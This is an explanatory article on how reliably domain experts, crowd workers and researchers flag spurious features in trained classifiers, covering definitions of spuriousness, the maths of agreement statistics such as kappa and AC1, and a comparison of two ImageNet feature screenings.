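# How reliably domain experts identify spurious features learned by machine-learning models

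## What it means to call a learned feature spurious

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a pattern that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not part of what makes that answer right. Models learn such patterns easily because training rewards correct predictions regardless of which patterns produce them. One remedy is to have a person review the patterns a trained model has learned and mark the ones it should not use. Papers usually call this person a domain expert, although students, crowd workers and machine-learning researchers have also done the job. Whether their judgments can be trusted is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what they are shown and what they take "spurious" to mean.

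### A bird classifier that relies on the background

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model could be right 95% of the time using only the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark, most recently in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

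A standard image classifier trained on these pictures reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues also measured its accuracy on four groups of test images, one for each pairing of bird and background. The lowest of the four, called the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. The average can still be high because each group is weighted by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land are such a small group that misclassifying 40% of them would lower the average by only about half a percentage point.

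A *feature* is a pattern inside a model that it can use to make predictions, such as one neuron, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers its internal units produce for a given input) or an image patch it has learned to match. In the example, a feature that responds to the shape of the beak is a *core feature*, since the beak belongs to the bird, while one that responds to bamboo is spurious. A model that relies on the bamboo instead of the beak is taking a *shortcut*. A feature is a *concept* once someone presents it in a form people can understand. A judge who decides that a feature is spurious *flags* it.

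A judge has little to dispute in Waterbirds, because the dataset's creators decided in advance that the background is irrelevant. Worst-group accuracy also depends on that decision, because it can't be computed until someone has defined the groups. The bird labels were less reliable, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a version of the dataset with corrected labels. Ordinary data comes with no list of irrelevant features, so the judge has to work from whatever display the researchers provide.

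### What the judge gets to see

A common way to display a learned feature is to show example images with heatmaps. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spurious Features Everywhere* for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each feature, they showed the five training images to which it contributed most, with a coloured overlay marking the regions responsible. They also showed a synthetic image, made by a program that starts from plain grey and adjusts the pixels until the feature responds strongly. One of the displays for the class "hummingbird" is full of bird feeders.

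A heatmap shows only a location. If the colour lies over a panda's flank, the viewer cannot tell whether the texture, the markings or the outline matters, and networks do use textures that people ignore. Synthetic images can be inconsistent. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points to one unit for which three runs with slightly different settings produced what look like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He also warns that, through confirmation bias, people who expect to see familiar concepts in such pictures will tend to find them.

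A concept bottleneck model scores a list of concepts for each image and then predicts the label from those scores alone, typically by a weighted sum. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, distinguish models whose concepts are image patches from models whose concepts are phrases such as "beach" or "grass", which a separate network matches against the image. With phrases, the judge may see only the words, which are quick to read, but the score may not measure what the phrase names. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that detectors trained to recognise named concepts often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on things merely correlated with the concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a "basketball" detector that may really detect orange, if basketballs are the only orange objects among the examples. Similarly, a judge could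 approve "webbed feet" in a bird classifier when the score behind the phrase depends on the amount of water in the image. Enouen and Galhotra add that after a judge removes some concepts, the remaining ones can still carry information from them.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active for any one input, according to *DECODE* (2026). The features have no names, so to find out what one stands for, someone collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" presumably relates to mathematics, and one that responds to "freind" and "recieve" to misspelling. The procedure is much the same for images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*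 (2026) kept the 50 patches that activated each feature most strongly, along with the full photographs they came from, so that a viewer could see each patch in context.

This display omits every input on which the feature should have responded but did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's top examples, then checked how many activated it. Among 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most five of the ten texts, including 23 that responded to at most two. Poorly matched texts do not seem to explain these failures, because human raters who did not know which texts were generated called 79% of the failed ones indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. The 82 features are only about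 6% of the sample, and the researchers had already filtered out roughly four fifths of the features, so the share among all features could be quite different. Still, a feature that a judge reads as "harmful requests" may detect only some arbitrary portion of them.

### Competing definitions

Statisticians call a relationship between two variables spurious when it is coincidental or due to some outside variable, and so not causal (Ye and colleagues, 2024, *The Clever Hans Mirage*). Machine-learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, classified 287 papers by their grounds for objecting to a correlation, allowing several grounds per paper. Only 12 appealed to causation. The most common objection, made in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data; 104 papers objected that it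 was irrelevant to the task, 80 that it was socially harmful, and 53 that a human would not use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user wanted. If they are right, an expert who calls a feature spurious can be correct under one definition and wrong under another. The feeder in the hummingbird pictures is a good feature to test this on.

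Under one definition, a feature is spurious if it is not part of the object. *SpurLens* (2025) applies this definition through three questions: can a feeder exist without a hummingbird, is it part of a hummingbird, and do all or almost all feeders have a hummingbird? The answers are yes, no and no, so the feeder is spurious, and the judge needed no access to the model to decide this. Bell and Wang counter that what counts as the object depends on the list of labels. One ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, shows a person posing with the catch. The angler counts as irrelevant there because the list includes "tench" but not "angler".

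Under a *causal* definition, a judge could defend calling a feeder in hummingbird photographs either spurious or not, depending on which change they imagine. Pasting a feeder into a photograph does not alter the correct label, which makes the feature spurious. But hanging a feeder in a garden attracts hummingbirds and so leads to photographs of them, which is a reason to say the feature is not spurious.

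Neuhaus and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what the classifier does. Let C be the set of images that contain the class object and S the set that contain the feature. The feature is *correlated* with the class if it occurs often with the object but also without it, so that both the overlap of C and S and the part of S outside C have members. It becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class. It is *harmful* if the feature alone is enough to trigger the class, in other words if the classifier predicts "hummingbird" on images in S that lie outside C. *Spawrious* (2023), a later benchmark built from pictures of dogs, adopts the same test for harm. ("Harmful" here means a wrong prediction, not the social harm in Bell and Wang's count.)

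The feeder meets all of these conditions. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers selected photographs that produced this result, so the demonstration proves that a feeder can be sufficient for the label but does not show how often it is. If the feeder had only raised the classifiers' confidence when a hummingbird was present, the feature would have been spurious but harmless. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that people also use context in this way.

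Enouen and Galhotra call a concept *undesired* if the expert does not want the model to use it. They allow an expert to keep a "spurious" concept that will work well in practice, or to remove a core one to see what the model would use instead. For example, an expert sorting an archive in which feeders rarely appear without hummingbirds might sensibly keep the feeder concept. If the camera will be mounted opposite a feeder, the expert should remove the concept, because otherwise the model will count every empty frame as a bird. On this definition, it is hard to see how an expert could be wrong to flag a concept, unless doing so defeats the expert's own purpose.

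### Who the judges are

Judging the feeder takes no special training, but judging many other features does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that responds to the black "necklace" on a Canada Warbler's chest. When the feature is suppressed, the classifier predicts Wilson's Warbler, a similar species without the marking. A birdwatcher would recognise the necklace as evidence of a Canada Warbler, but somebody else might mistake it for a shadow. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to use a metal token radiology technicians place on the patient. The token appears in a corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Anyone told what the token is can see that it isn't part of a lung, but recognising it unaided, and knowing why it might predict disease, takes familiarity with how hospitals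 make X-rays.

So it matters whether the judges in a study have training in the subject (ornithologists, physicians), in machine learning, or in neither, as with most crowd workers. Machine-learning researchers, who were the judges for Neuhaus and colleagues, are more likely to know that a heatmap can mislead and that a suspicion about a model needs a test, but they have no particular advantage in judging features of warblers. People with neither kind of training still have everyday knowledge, which is probably enough to judge features such as feeders and beaches. Calling the judges "students" doesn't show which kind of training they have unless the study also reports what they studied.

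### Agreement is not correctness

A judge's flags are worth acting on if they are both reliable and valid. They are *reliable* if another judge, shown the same features, would flag the same ones. They are *valid* if the model uses the flagged features and that use causes errors.

None of the displays shows whether the model uses the feature. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in predictions. Example images are evidence only about activation, not about the effect on predictions. He cites experiments in which removing units that seemed to represent a concept lowered accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

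To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change the input or find examples where the feature's usual label is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, add the suspected feature to an input that lacks it and measure the probability the model then gives to the associated class. They call the model normal if that probability is below 0.1. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) takes examples that contain a feature but not its usual label, and tests whether the model still predicts that label more often than when the feature is absent. Errors need a separate check, such as worst-group accuracy, because a model can use a feature without making errors if the feature and the class always occur together.

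If two judges apply the same definition to the same feature and only one flags it as spurious, one of them is wrong, so frequent disagreement means frequent error. But agreement doesn't show that they are right, since the same display may have misled both, or they may share an expectation about what a model should be doing.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked neurons at random from BERT, an early language model, and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. Two annotators from the team then looked for a pattern in each set. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, and they disagreed on only two. In sets of randomly drawn sentences, both found a pattern in 4 of 29, and they disagreed on 11. By the usual standards, the neurons look meaningful and the annotators look reliable.

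The researchers then compared results across text collections. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages they described historical events, or perhaps just opened with a date, and on novels they described people pulling things from pockets and briefcases. The neurons examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns over four collections. Random directions in the model's activations produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, about as often as neurons did. The annotators only had to say whether a pattern was present, which is simpler than deciding whether a feature is spurious. They were right about the sentences they saw, but it would have been a mistake to treat those sentences as a description of the neuron. Checking a second collection of text revealed this problem, which a third annotator reading the same ten sentences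 would probably have missed.

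## How agreement between judges is measured

When two judges independently decide which of the same *n* features are spurious, both flag *a* of them, only the first judge flags *b*, only the second flags *c*, and neither flags *d*. The common measures of agreement all use these counts and differ mainly in how they treat *d*. When most features go unflagged, the choice of measure can determine whether a pair of judges looks reliable.

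### Measures for two judges

*Raw agreement* is the share of features on which the judges made the same decision, (*a* + *d*) / *n*.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects raw agreement for chance. Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed it in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales* (1960). If one judge flags a share *p* of the features, the other flags a share *q*, and their choices have nothing to do with each other, they will still agree on a share *E* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Writing *R* for raw agreement,

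kappa = (*R* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

*Flag overlap*, or the Jaccard index, is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*). *Positive agreement*, or the Dice index, is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). Both leave out the features that neither judge flagged. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* treats this omission as a fundamental difference between positive agreement and the other agreement statistics. Positive agreement is the probability that a flag chosen at random from all those the two judges placed is on a feature the other judge also flagged. The two indices always rank pairs of judges in the same order, since positive agreement equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap.

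### Two worked examples

Two judges review the same 150 features and flag 10 each. Both flag 5 of the same features (*a*), each flags 5 that the other does not (*b* and *c*), and neither flags the remaining 135 (*d*). Raw agreement is 140/150, or 93.3%. Chance agreement is (10/150)² + (140/150)² = 0.876, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = 0.46. Flag overlap is 5/15 = 0.33, and positive agreement is 10/20 = 0.50.

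Another pair of judges sees only 20 features. Each judge again flags 10, and both flag 7 of the same features, so *a* = 7, *b* = 3, *c* = 3 and *d* = 7. Raw agreement is 14/20, or 70%. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. Flag overlap is 7/13 = 0.54, and positive agreement is 14/20 = 0.70.

| | 150-feature pair | 20-feature pair |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 93.3% | 70.0% |
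| Chance agreement | 87.6% | 50.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Flag overlap | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The 150-feature pair scores much higher than the 20-feature pair on raw agreement and slightly higher on kappa, but lower on flag overlap and positive agreement.

The large gap in raw agreement is mostly due to how rarely the judges flag features. Two judges who each flag 10 of 150 features can disagree on at most 20, so their raw agreement is at least 86.7%, even if they never flag the same feature. Nearly all the features they agree on are ones that neither flagged. Two judges who each flag 10 of 20 features could agree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of them.

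Flag overlap avoids this problem but doesn't correct for chance agreement. Judges who each picked 10 of 20 features at random would share 5 on average, giving an overlap of 0.33, the same as for the 150-feature pair. Judges who each picked 10 of 150 at random would share only 0.67 on average, so 5 shared flags among 150 features are much stronger evidence than 5 among 20 that both judges were responding to something in the features. When both judges flag the same number of features, kappa is the number of shared flags minus the number expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. This gives (5 − 0.67) / (10 − 0.67) = 0.46 for the 150-feature pair and (7 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.40 for the 20-feature pair.

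The best measure depends on how the flags will be used. If an engineer will delete every feature that one judge flags, positive agreement is the most useful measure because it estimates the share of those deletions that a second judge would also have made. That share is half in the 150-feature case and 70% in the 20-feature case. Kappa is better for assessing whether the judges can tell spurious features from core ones at all.

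### More judges, or missing decisions

Joseph Fleiss, in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971), extended the chance correction to any fixed number of judges. If *f* of *r* judges flag a feature, the share of pairs of judges who agree on it is

[*f*(*f* − 1) + (*r* − *f*)(*r* − *f* − 1)] / [*r*(*r* − 1)]

*Fleiss' kappa* is based on the share of judge pairs that agree on each feature. If two of three judges flag a feature, one of the three pairs agrees. The observed agreement *R* is the average of this share over all features. Chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of all judges' decisions that are flags. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Different people can judge different features, as long as each feature gets the same number of decisions.

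*Krippendorff's alpha* drops that last requirement. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for researchers who code the content of texts, beginning with *Bivariate Agreement Coefficients for Reliability of Data* (1970). Alpha is 1 − *D*/*D*ₑ, where *D* is the rate at which two decisions on the same feature differ, and *D*ₑ is the same rate for two decisions drawn from the whole pool regardless of feature. Features count in proportion to the number of judges who decided on them, and a feature with only one decision is excluded because there is no second decision to compare it with. Alpha therefore suits a study in which some judges ran out of time. In the two worked examples, alpha is 0.47 and 0.42, close to kappa.

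### The trouble with kappa when flags are rare

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two results they considered paradoxical. Judges can have very high raw agreement but a low kappa if nearly all the answers are the same, and kappa can rise when the judges differ in how often they give each answer. Suppose that in the 20-feature example one judge had flagged 13 features and the other had flagged 7 of those 13. Raw agreement would still be 70% and flag overlap 0.54, but kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.45. Fleiss' version would stay at 0.40 because it uses the judges' average flag rate.

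Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how the first paradox arises. Take two judges who each have a probability *q* of being right about any feature, spurious or core, and who make their mistakes independently. If a share *s* of the features is spurious, Gwet's formula reduces to

kappa = *s*(1 − *s*)(2*q* − 1)² / [*s*(1 − *s*)(2*q* − 1)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]

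If judges are right 90% of the time, their raw agreement is 82% regardless of how many features are spurious. But kappa is 0.64 if half the features are spurious and only 0.25 if 5% are. The judges are equally skilled in both cases, so it seems wrong to call them less reliable when fewer features are spurious.

A low kappa is a misleading measure of the judges' skill, but it is a useful warning that their flags are unreliable. When 5% of the features are spurious, these judges correctly flag 4.5% of all features and wrongly flag another 9.5%, so about two thirds of each judge's flags are mistakes. Positive agreement also falls, from 0.82 to 0.36.

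Gwet's remedy is the coefficient AC1. He argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every decision as a possible guess, whereas judges guess only when they are unsure. AC1 has the same form as kappa but takes chance agreement to be 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the two judges' average flag rate. This value never exceeds one half and shrinks as flags become rarer. For the 20-feature pair, chance agreement is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.40, the same as kappa. For the 150-feature pair, chance agreement is 0.124 instead of the 0.876 used in kappa, and AC1 is 0.92.

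Gwet tested kappa and AC1 on simulated judges who guessed 5% of the time, with 95% of cases in one category. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was within 1% of it. But both the simulation and his definition of true reliability assumed that judges are always right unless they guess, and that they guess each answer half the time. A judge who is unsure whether a feature is spurious may well leave it unflagged every time instead of guessing at random.

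A more serious objection is that AC1 can be high even when the judges share few or no flags. Two judges who each flag 10 of 150 features at random will have a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.86. In Gwet's own illustration of the paradox, two raters sort 125 people into two categories. One puts 2 people in the rare category, and the other puts 5 different people there. Raw agreement is 94.4%, the chance-corrected coefficient that Gwet calculates is −0.03, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the negative value counterintuitive, but if the rare category were "spurious", the judges would not have agreed on a single flag, and 0.94 would be the misleading value. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so a study cannot switch to AC1 and keep the verbal labels used for kappa.

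In a companion paper, also from 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed instead reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. Negative agreement is 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*). For the 150-feature pair, positive agreement is 0.50 and negative agreement is 0.96, so the judges agree much more about which features to keep than about which to remove. Neither value corrects for chance, so kappa is still worth reporting alongside them.

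### What a study's design allows

None of these measures can recover information that a study did not collect or publish. In a common design, several people vote on each feature and the study reports only the majority decision. With five judges, a 5–0 vote then looks the same as a 3–2 vote, although all ten pairs of judges agree in the first and only four pairs agree in the second.

In another design, a second judge reviews only the features that the first judge flagged. The second judge can reject flags but cannot add any, so *c* and *d* remain unknown. For example, the first judge might flag 10 of 150 features and the second might confirm 5 of them. Kappa would be 0.65 if the second judge would have flagged none of the other 140 features, and 0.08 if the second judge would have flagged 40 of them. The confirmation rate is 50% in both cases. The second judge's decisions are also not independent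 if they know that a colleague has already flagged the features.

Kappa also depends on the mix of features in the sample, as Gwet's formula shows. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared a program's judgments with a language model's on whether sparse autoencoder features correspond to a coherent group of words, and found an average kappa of 0.83. For each layer tested, the sample contained 1,000 features that the program called coherent and 1,000 that it did not. With this even split, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to 91.5% raw agreement. If the language model matched the program equally often on both kinds of feature, kappa would be only about 0.48 in a set where the program called 5% of the features coherent. Similarly, if researchers add suspicious features to a sample so that judges have some to find, the resulting kappa will not apply to the full set.

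Even a well-designed study may contain too few features or judges to say much. Fleiss, Cohen and Brian Everitt (1969) derived a standard error for kappa, which Gwet reproduces. When both judges flag the same share *p* of the features, the variance is

{ (*a*/*n*)[1 − 2*p*(1 − kappa)]² + (*d*/*n*)[1 − 2(1 − *p*)(1 − kappa)]² + ((*b* + *c*)/*n*)(1 − kappa)² − [kappa − *E*(1 − kappa)]² } / [*n*(1 − *E*)²]

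For the 150-feature pair, the four terms in the numerator are 0.0287, 0, 0.0191 and less than 0.0001, and the denominator is 2.32. This gives a variance of 0.0206, a standard error of 0.144 and a 95% interval of 0.46 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or about 0.18 to 0.75. Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the usual verbal labels for kappa, including "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60 and "substantial" up to 0.80. The interval therefore runs from slight to substantial. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. For the 20-feature pair, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0 to 0.80, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.40 means very little. The formula can also underestimate the variance in small samples. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases and one rare category,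 its estimates averaged about a fifth of the true variance.

This interval describes how much kappa might change if the same two judges rated other features. It doesn't include the variation from choosing different judges, which Gwet explicitly leaves out of his calculations. Suppose a study recruits three separate pairs of judges and finds kappas of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, but its 95% interval across pairs runs from −0.10 to 0.90 (using the *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom). Three judges who all rate the same features also form three pairs, but each judge belongs to two of them, so one unusual judge affects two of the three kappas.

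### Agreeing on what a feature shows

To flag a feature as spurious, a judge must decide what it responds to and then whether the model should use it. Judges can agree on one decision and not the other. Two judges may both see water in the example images but disagree about whether water is spurious, perhaps because they define the term differently. Or they may both flag a feature that one takes for bamboo and the other for the colour green. Several studies measure how well people agree on what a feature shows, so it would be a mistake to quote their figures as agreement about spuriousness.

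In an early study, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues took a network trained to recognise bird species and attached a small second network that reproduced its score for each species from 5 features instead of the original layer's 4,096. For 12 species, they made about 1,500 heatmaps of the features that contributed most to the correct species' score. Five annotators, whose training the researchers do not describe, sorted the heatmaps for each species into groups and gave the groups names such as "eye" or "open wing". They could leave a heatmap unnamed if it made no sense to them.

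The annotators mostly agreed about which heatmaps to name, with an average overlap of 0.79 between two annotators' sets of named heatmaps. But they named 60% to 80% of the heatmaps for most species, so a good part of that overlap would have occurred by chance. If each annotator named 70% of the heatmaps at random, the expected overlap would be 0.54. At that naming rate, an overlap of 0.79 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.61.

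Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared annotators by finding the best match between their groups of heatmaps. With one-to-one matching, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into matched groups. The figure was 91% when one group could match several (so that "wing" could cover both "open wing" and "body"). These percentages are not corrected for chance, and choosing the best match raises them. The annotators agreed less on names. Under one-to-one matching, only 57% of the matched heatmaps had names with the same meaning, although 98% had names that were at least compatible, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". So the annotators often grouped the same heatmaps but described them differently, which matters if the next judge sees only the description.

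These annotators were not asked whether a feature was spurious. Some of the heatmaps they left unnamed highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear patch of background, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggest that such heatmaps may indicate a problem with the classifier. If so, a study of naming leaves out some of the features that matter most to a study of spuriousness.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features in a language model. Their system writes three descriptions of each feature: what text activates it, what words it makes the model more likely to produce, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature activates on text about tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated 40 features independently, without seeing the system's own scores. The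 task required knowledge of how such features work, so machine-learning researchers were arguably the right experts for it.

The two researchers agreed on whether the description of the connection was plausible (at least 4 on a five-point scale) for 92.5% of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. They agreed less often, for 70.0% of the features and with a kappa of 0.576, when classifying the connection as "equivalent" (the same concept on both sides), "shift" (different concepts with a clear link) or "break" (no link established). With so few features, both kappas are uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Liu and colleagues had also chosen the features to include low, middle and high scores, which probably made it easier to agree on plausibility than it would be in a random sample.

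The kappa of 0.576, together with 70.0% raw agreement, implies that chance agreement was about 29%. Two people who use three labels in the same proportions will agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the researchers must have used the labels in different proportions. One of them may, for instance, have been readier to see a link where the other saw a break, but this can't be checked without the full table of answers. A similar difference between two judges of spurious features would mean that one was stricter, which a clearer definition might fix.

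A study of agreement on spurious features should therefore publish at least the four counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for every pair of judges, or preferably each judge's decision on each feature. Readers can use those decisions to calculate every measure described here, including ones the researchers did not report. The study should also state how many features the judges saw, how the researchers selected those features, what training the judges had, what definition of "spurious" they received, and whether they could see one another's answers.

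## Two screenings of ImageNet features, by crowd workers and by researchers

Between 2021 and 2023, two teams had people screen the features of classifiers trained on ImageNet. One team had five crowd workers vote on each of 5,000 features. The other had one machine-learning researcher judge 10,000 features, and a second person then checked the ones the researcher had flagged. Neither team reported how often its judges agreed. The two screenings can still be compared by how long they took and how many features were flagged, and there is some evidence about whether the flags were right.

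### Five crowd workers per feature

For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) recruited judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The features were single neurons from a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. The network had undergone *adversarial training*, in which the training images include small alterations designed to fool it. Neurons in such "robust" networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, Singla and Feizi ranked the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the output, multiplying a neuron's average activation on images the network assigned to the class by the weight connecting that neuron to the class's score. They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 features to judge.

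Each worker saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly, heatmaps of the same images, and copies that a program had altered to activate the neuron even more. The worker also saw the name and definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary photographs of the object. The worker chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a reason. Singla and Feizi counted a feature as spurious if at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background". They counted 160 of the 1,160 features (13.8%) as spurious, in 93 classes, including all five features for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

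The final version of the study asked workers only what the highlighted region belongs to, so they did not have to decide what "spurious" means. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label, and workers flagged the limbs of dogs as spurious because a dog is recognisable without them.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, put the same question to workers for the remaining 768 classes. By majority vote, the workers flagged 468 of 3,840 features, or 12.2%. With the original 160, that makes 628, but the paper reports 630 without explaining the difference. Of the 1,000 classes, 357 have at least one flagged feature.

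In the extension, 137 workers completed an average of 140.15 tasks each, at $0.10 per task and about $8 an hour. That makes 19,200 judgements, exactly five for each of the 3,840 features. The original study reported that 205 workers averaged 5.66 tasks each, which would make only 1,160 judgements, or one per feature. Singla and Feizi most likely divided the number of features by the number of workers and forgot that each feature had five votes, in which case the true average was about 28.

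The original study admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, and Singla and Feizi rejected short or generic reasons. These rules select for diligent workers but don't test their knowledge of birds or neural networks.

Neither paper gives an agreement statistic for its study. Singla and Feizi posted the workers' anonymised answers with the dataset, so readers should be able to calculate one. The workers were unanimous in the two examples printed with all five workers' reasons, a spider's legs and a grouse's feathers.

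Neuhaus and colleagues, who ran the other screening, found a less favorable example in the class "groom", where four of the five neurons respond to nearly the same images. The workers flagged three of the four and passed the other. Three of these votes were 3–2 and one was 4–1, so only 45% of the pairs of workers agreed, slightly fewer than the 50% or so expected by chance. Neuhaus and colleagues singled out this class for its duplicated images, not its split votes, so it is an unplanned test of whether the procedure gives the same answer for nearly identical images. The answers were consistent in the two other classes they singled out for the same reason, "badger" and "king snake", where the workers judged all the near-duplicates to be core.

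Both papers also report a separate study of the heatmaps, with a result of about 95% that a reader could easily mistake for agreement. For each of the 160 flagged features, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most, and asked five workers whether the heatmaps marked the same thing on the top five images as on the bottom five. A majority said "same" for 152 features, or 95%. The extension used the top 260 images and also checked unflagged features. Its workers judged the heatmaps to mark the same thing for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. These results measure how well the five images on display represented the rest, not whether a flag was right. For 83 of the extension's 630 flagged features, the five images may not have represented the rest well.

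### One researcher and a second check

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They also started from a robust ResNet-50 with 2,048 neurons in its next-to-last layer. To score an image for a class, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by that class's weight for the neuron, then adds up the products and a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues recorded the 2,048 products for every training image of the class and subtracted the class average to get each image's difference from a typical member of the class.

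*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is called a component. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, neurons that respond to parts of feeders will tend to activate together on those photographs, and a component can capture the whole group. Because the directions are at right angles, a judge is also less likely to see the same thing in two components than in two neurons.

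The components divide up the class score exactly:

score = constant + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₂₀₄₈

Here *c*ₗ is the contribution of component *l* to the score for one image. It equals the projection of the image's difference from the class average onto the component, multiplied by the sum of the component's entries. A large positive *c*ₗ means that the component raised the network's score for that class.

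Showing a judge all 2,048 components for each class would be impractical, so Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the most variation. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase *c*ₗ. They kept the ten components whose synthetic images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. This favours components that can make the network predict the class by themselves, although many of their synthetic images will just show the class object.

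Before flagging a component, the judge had to find that its synthetic image, the five training images with the largest *c*ₗ and the heatmaps met all three of these conditions:

- the synthetic image mainly shows an object that does not belong to the class;
- the five training images consistently show that object;
- the heatmaps mostly mark something other than the class object.

A machine-learning researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, roughly 45 seconds per class, and flagged 337 of the 10,000 components. Another person checked those 337 and rejected 15, leaving 322 flags in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues contrast this "unanimous vote" with the crowd's majority vote. However, the second person did not look at the 9,663 components the researcher had not flagged, so the vote was unanimous only about the flags, and kappa cannot be calculated.

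### Time and flag rates

At the published pay of $0.10 per task and $8 an hour, a crowd worker would have completed 80 tasks an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Workers could also earn a bonus for detailed reasons, and if the hourly figure includes bonuses, the tasks took somewhat longer. The crowd's times and all the rates in the table are calculated from the published figures. The researchers' column leaves out the time for the second check, which Neuhaus and colleagues do not report.

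| | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Features shown | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Features shown per class | 5 | 10 |
| Time per judgement | 45 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Judging time per feature | 225 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Total judging time | about 313 hours | about 13 hours |
| Features flagged | 628 | 337 (322 after the check) |
| Flag rate | 12.6% | 3.4% (3.2% after the check) |
| Classes with a flag | 357 | 233 |
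| Flags per hour | 2 | about 25 |

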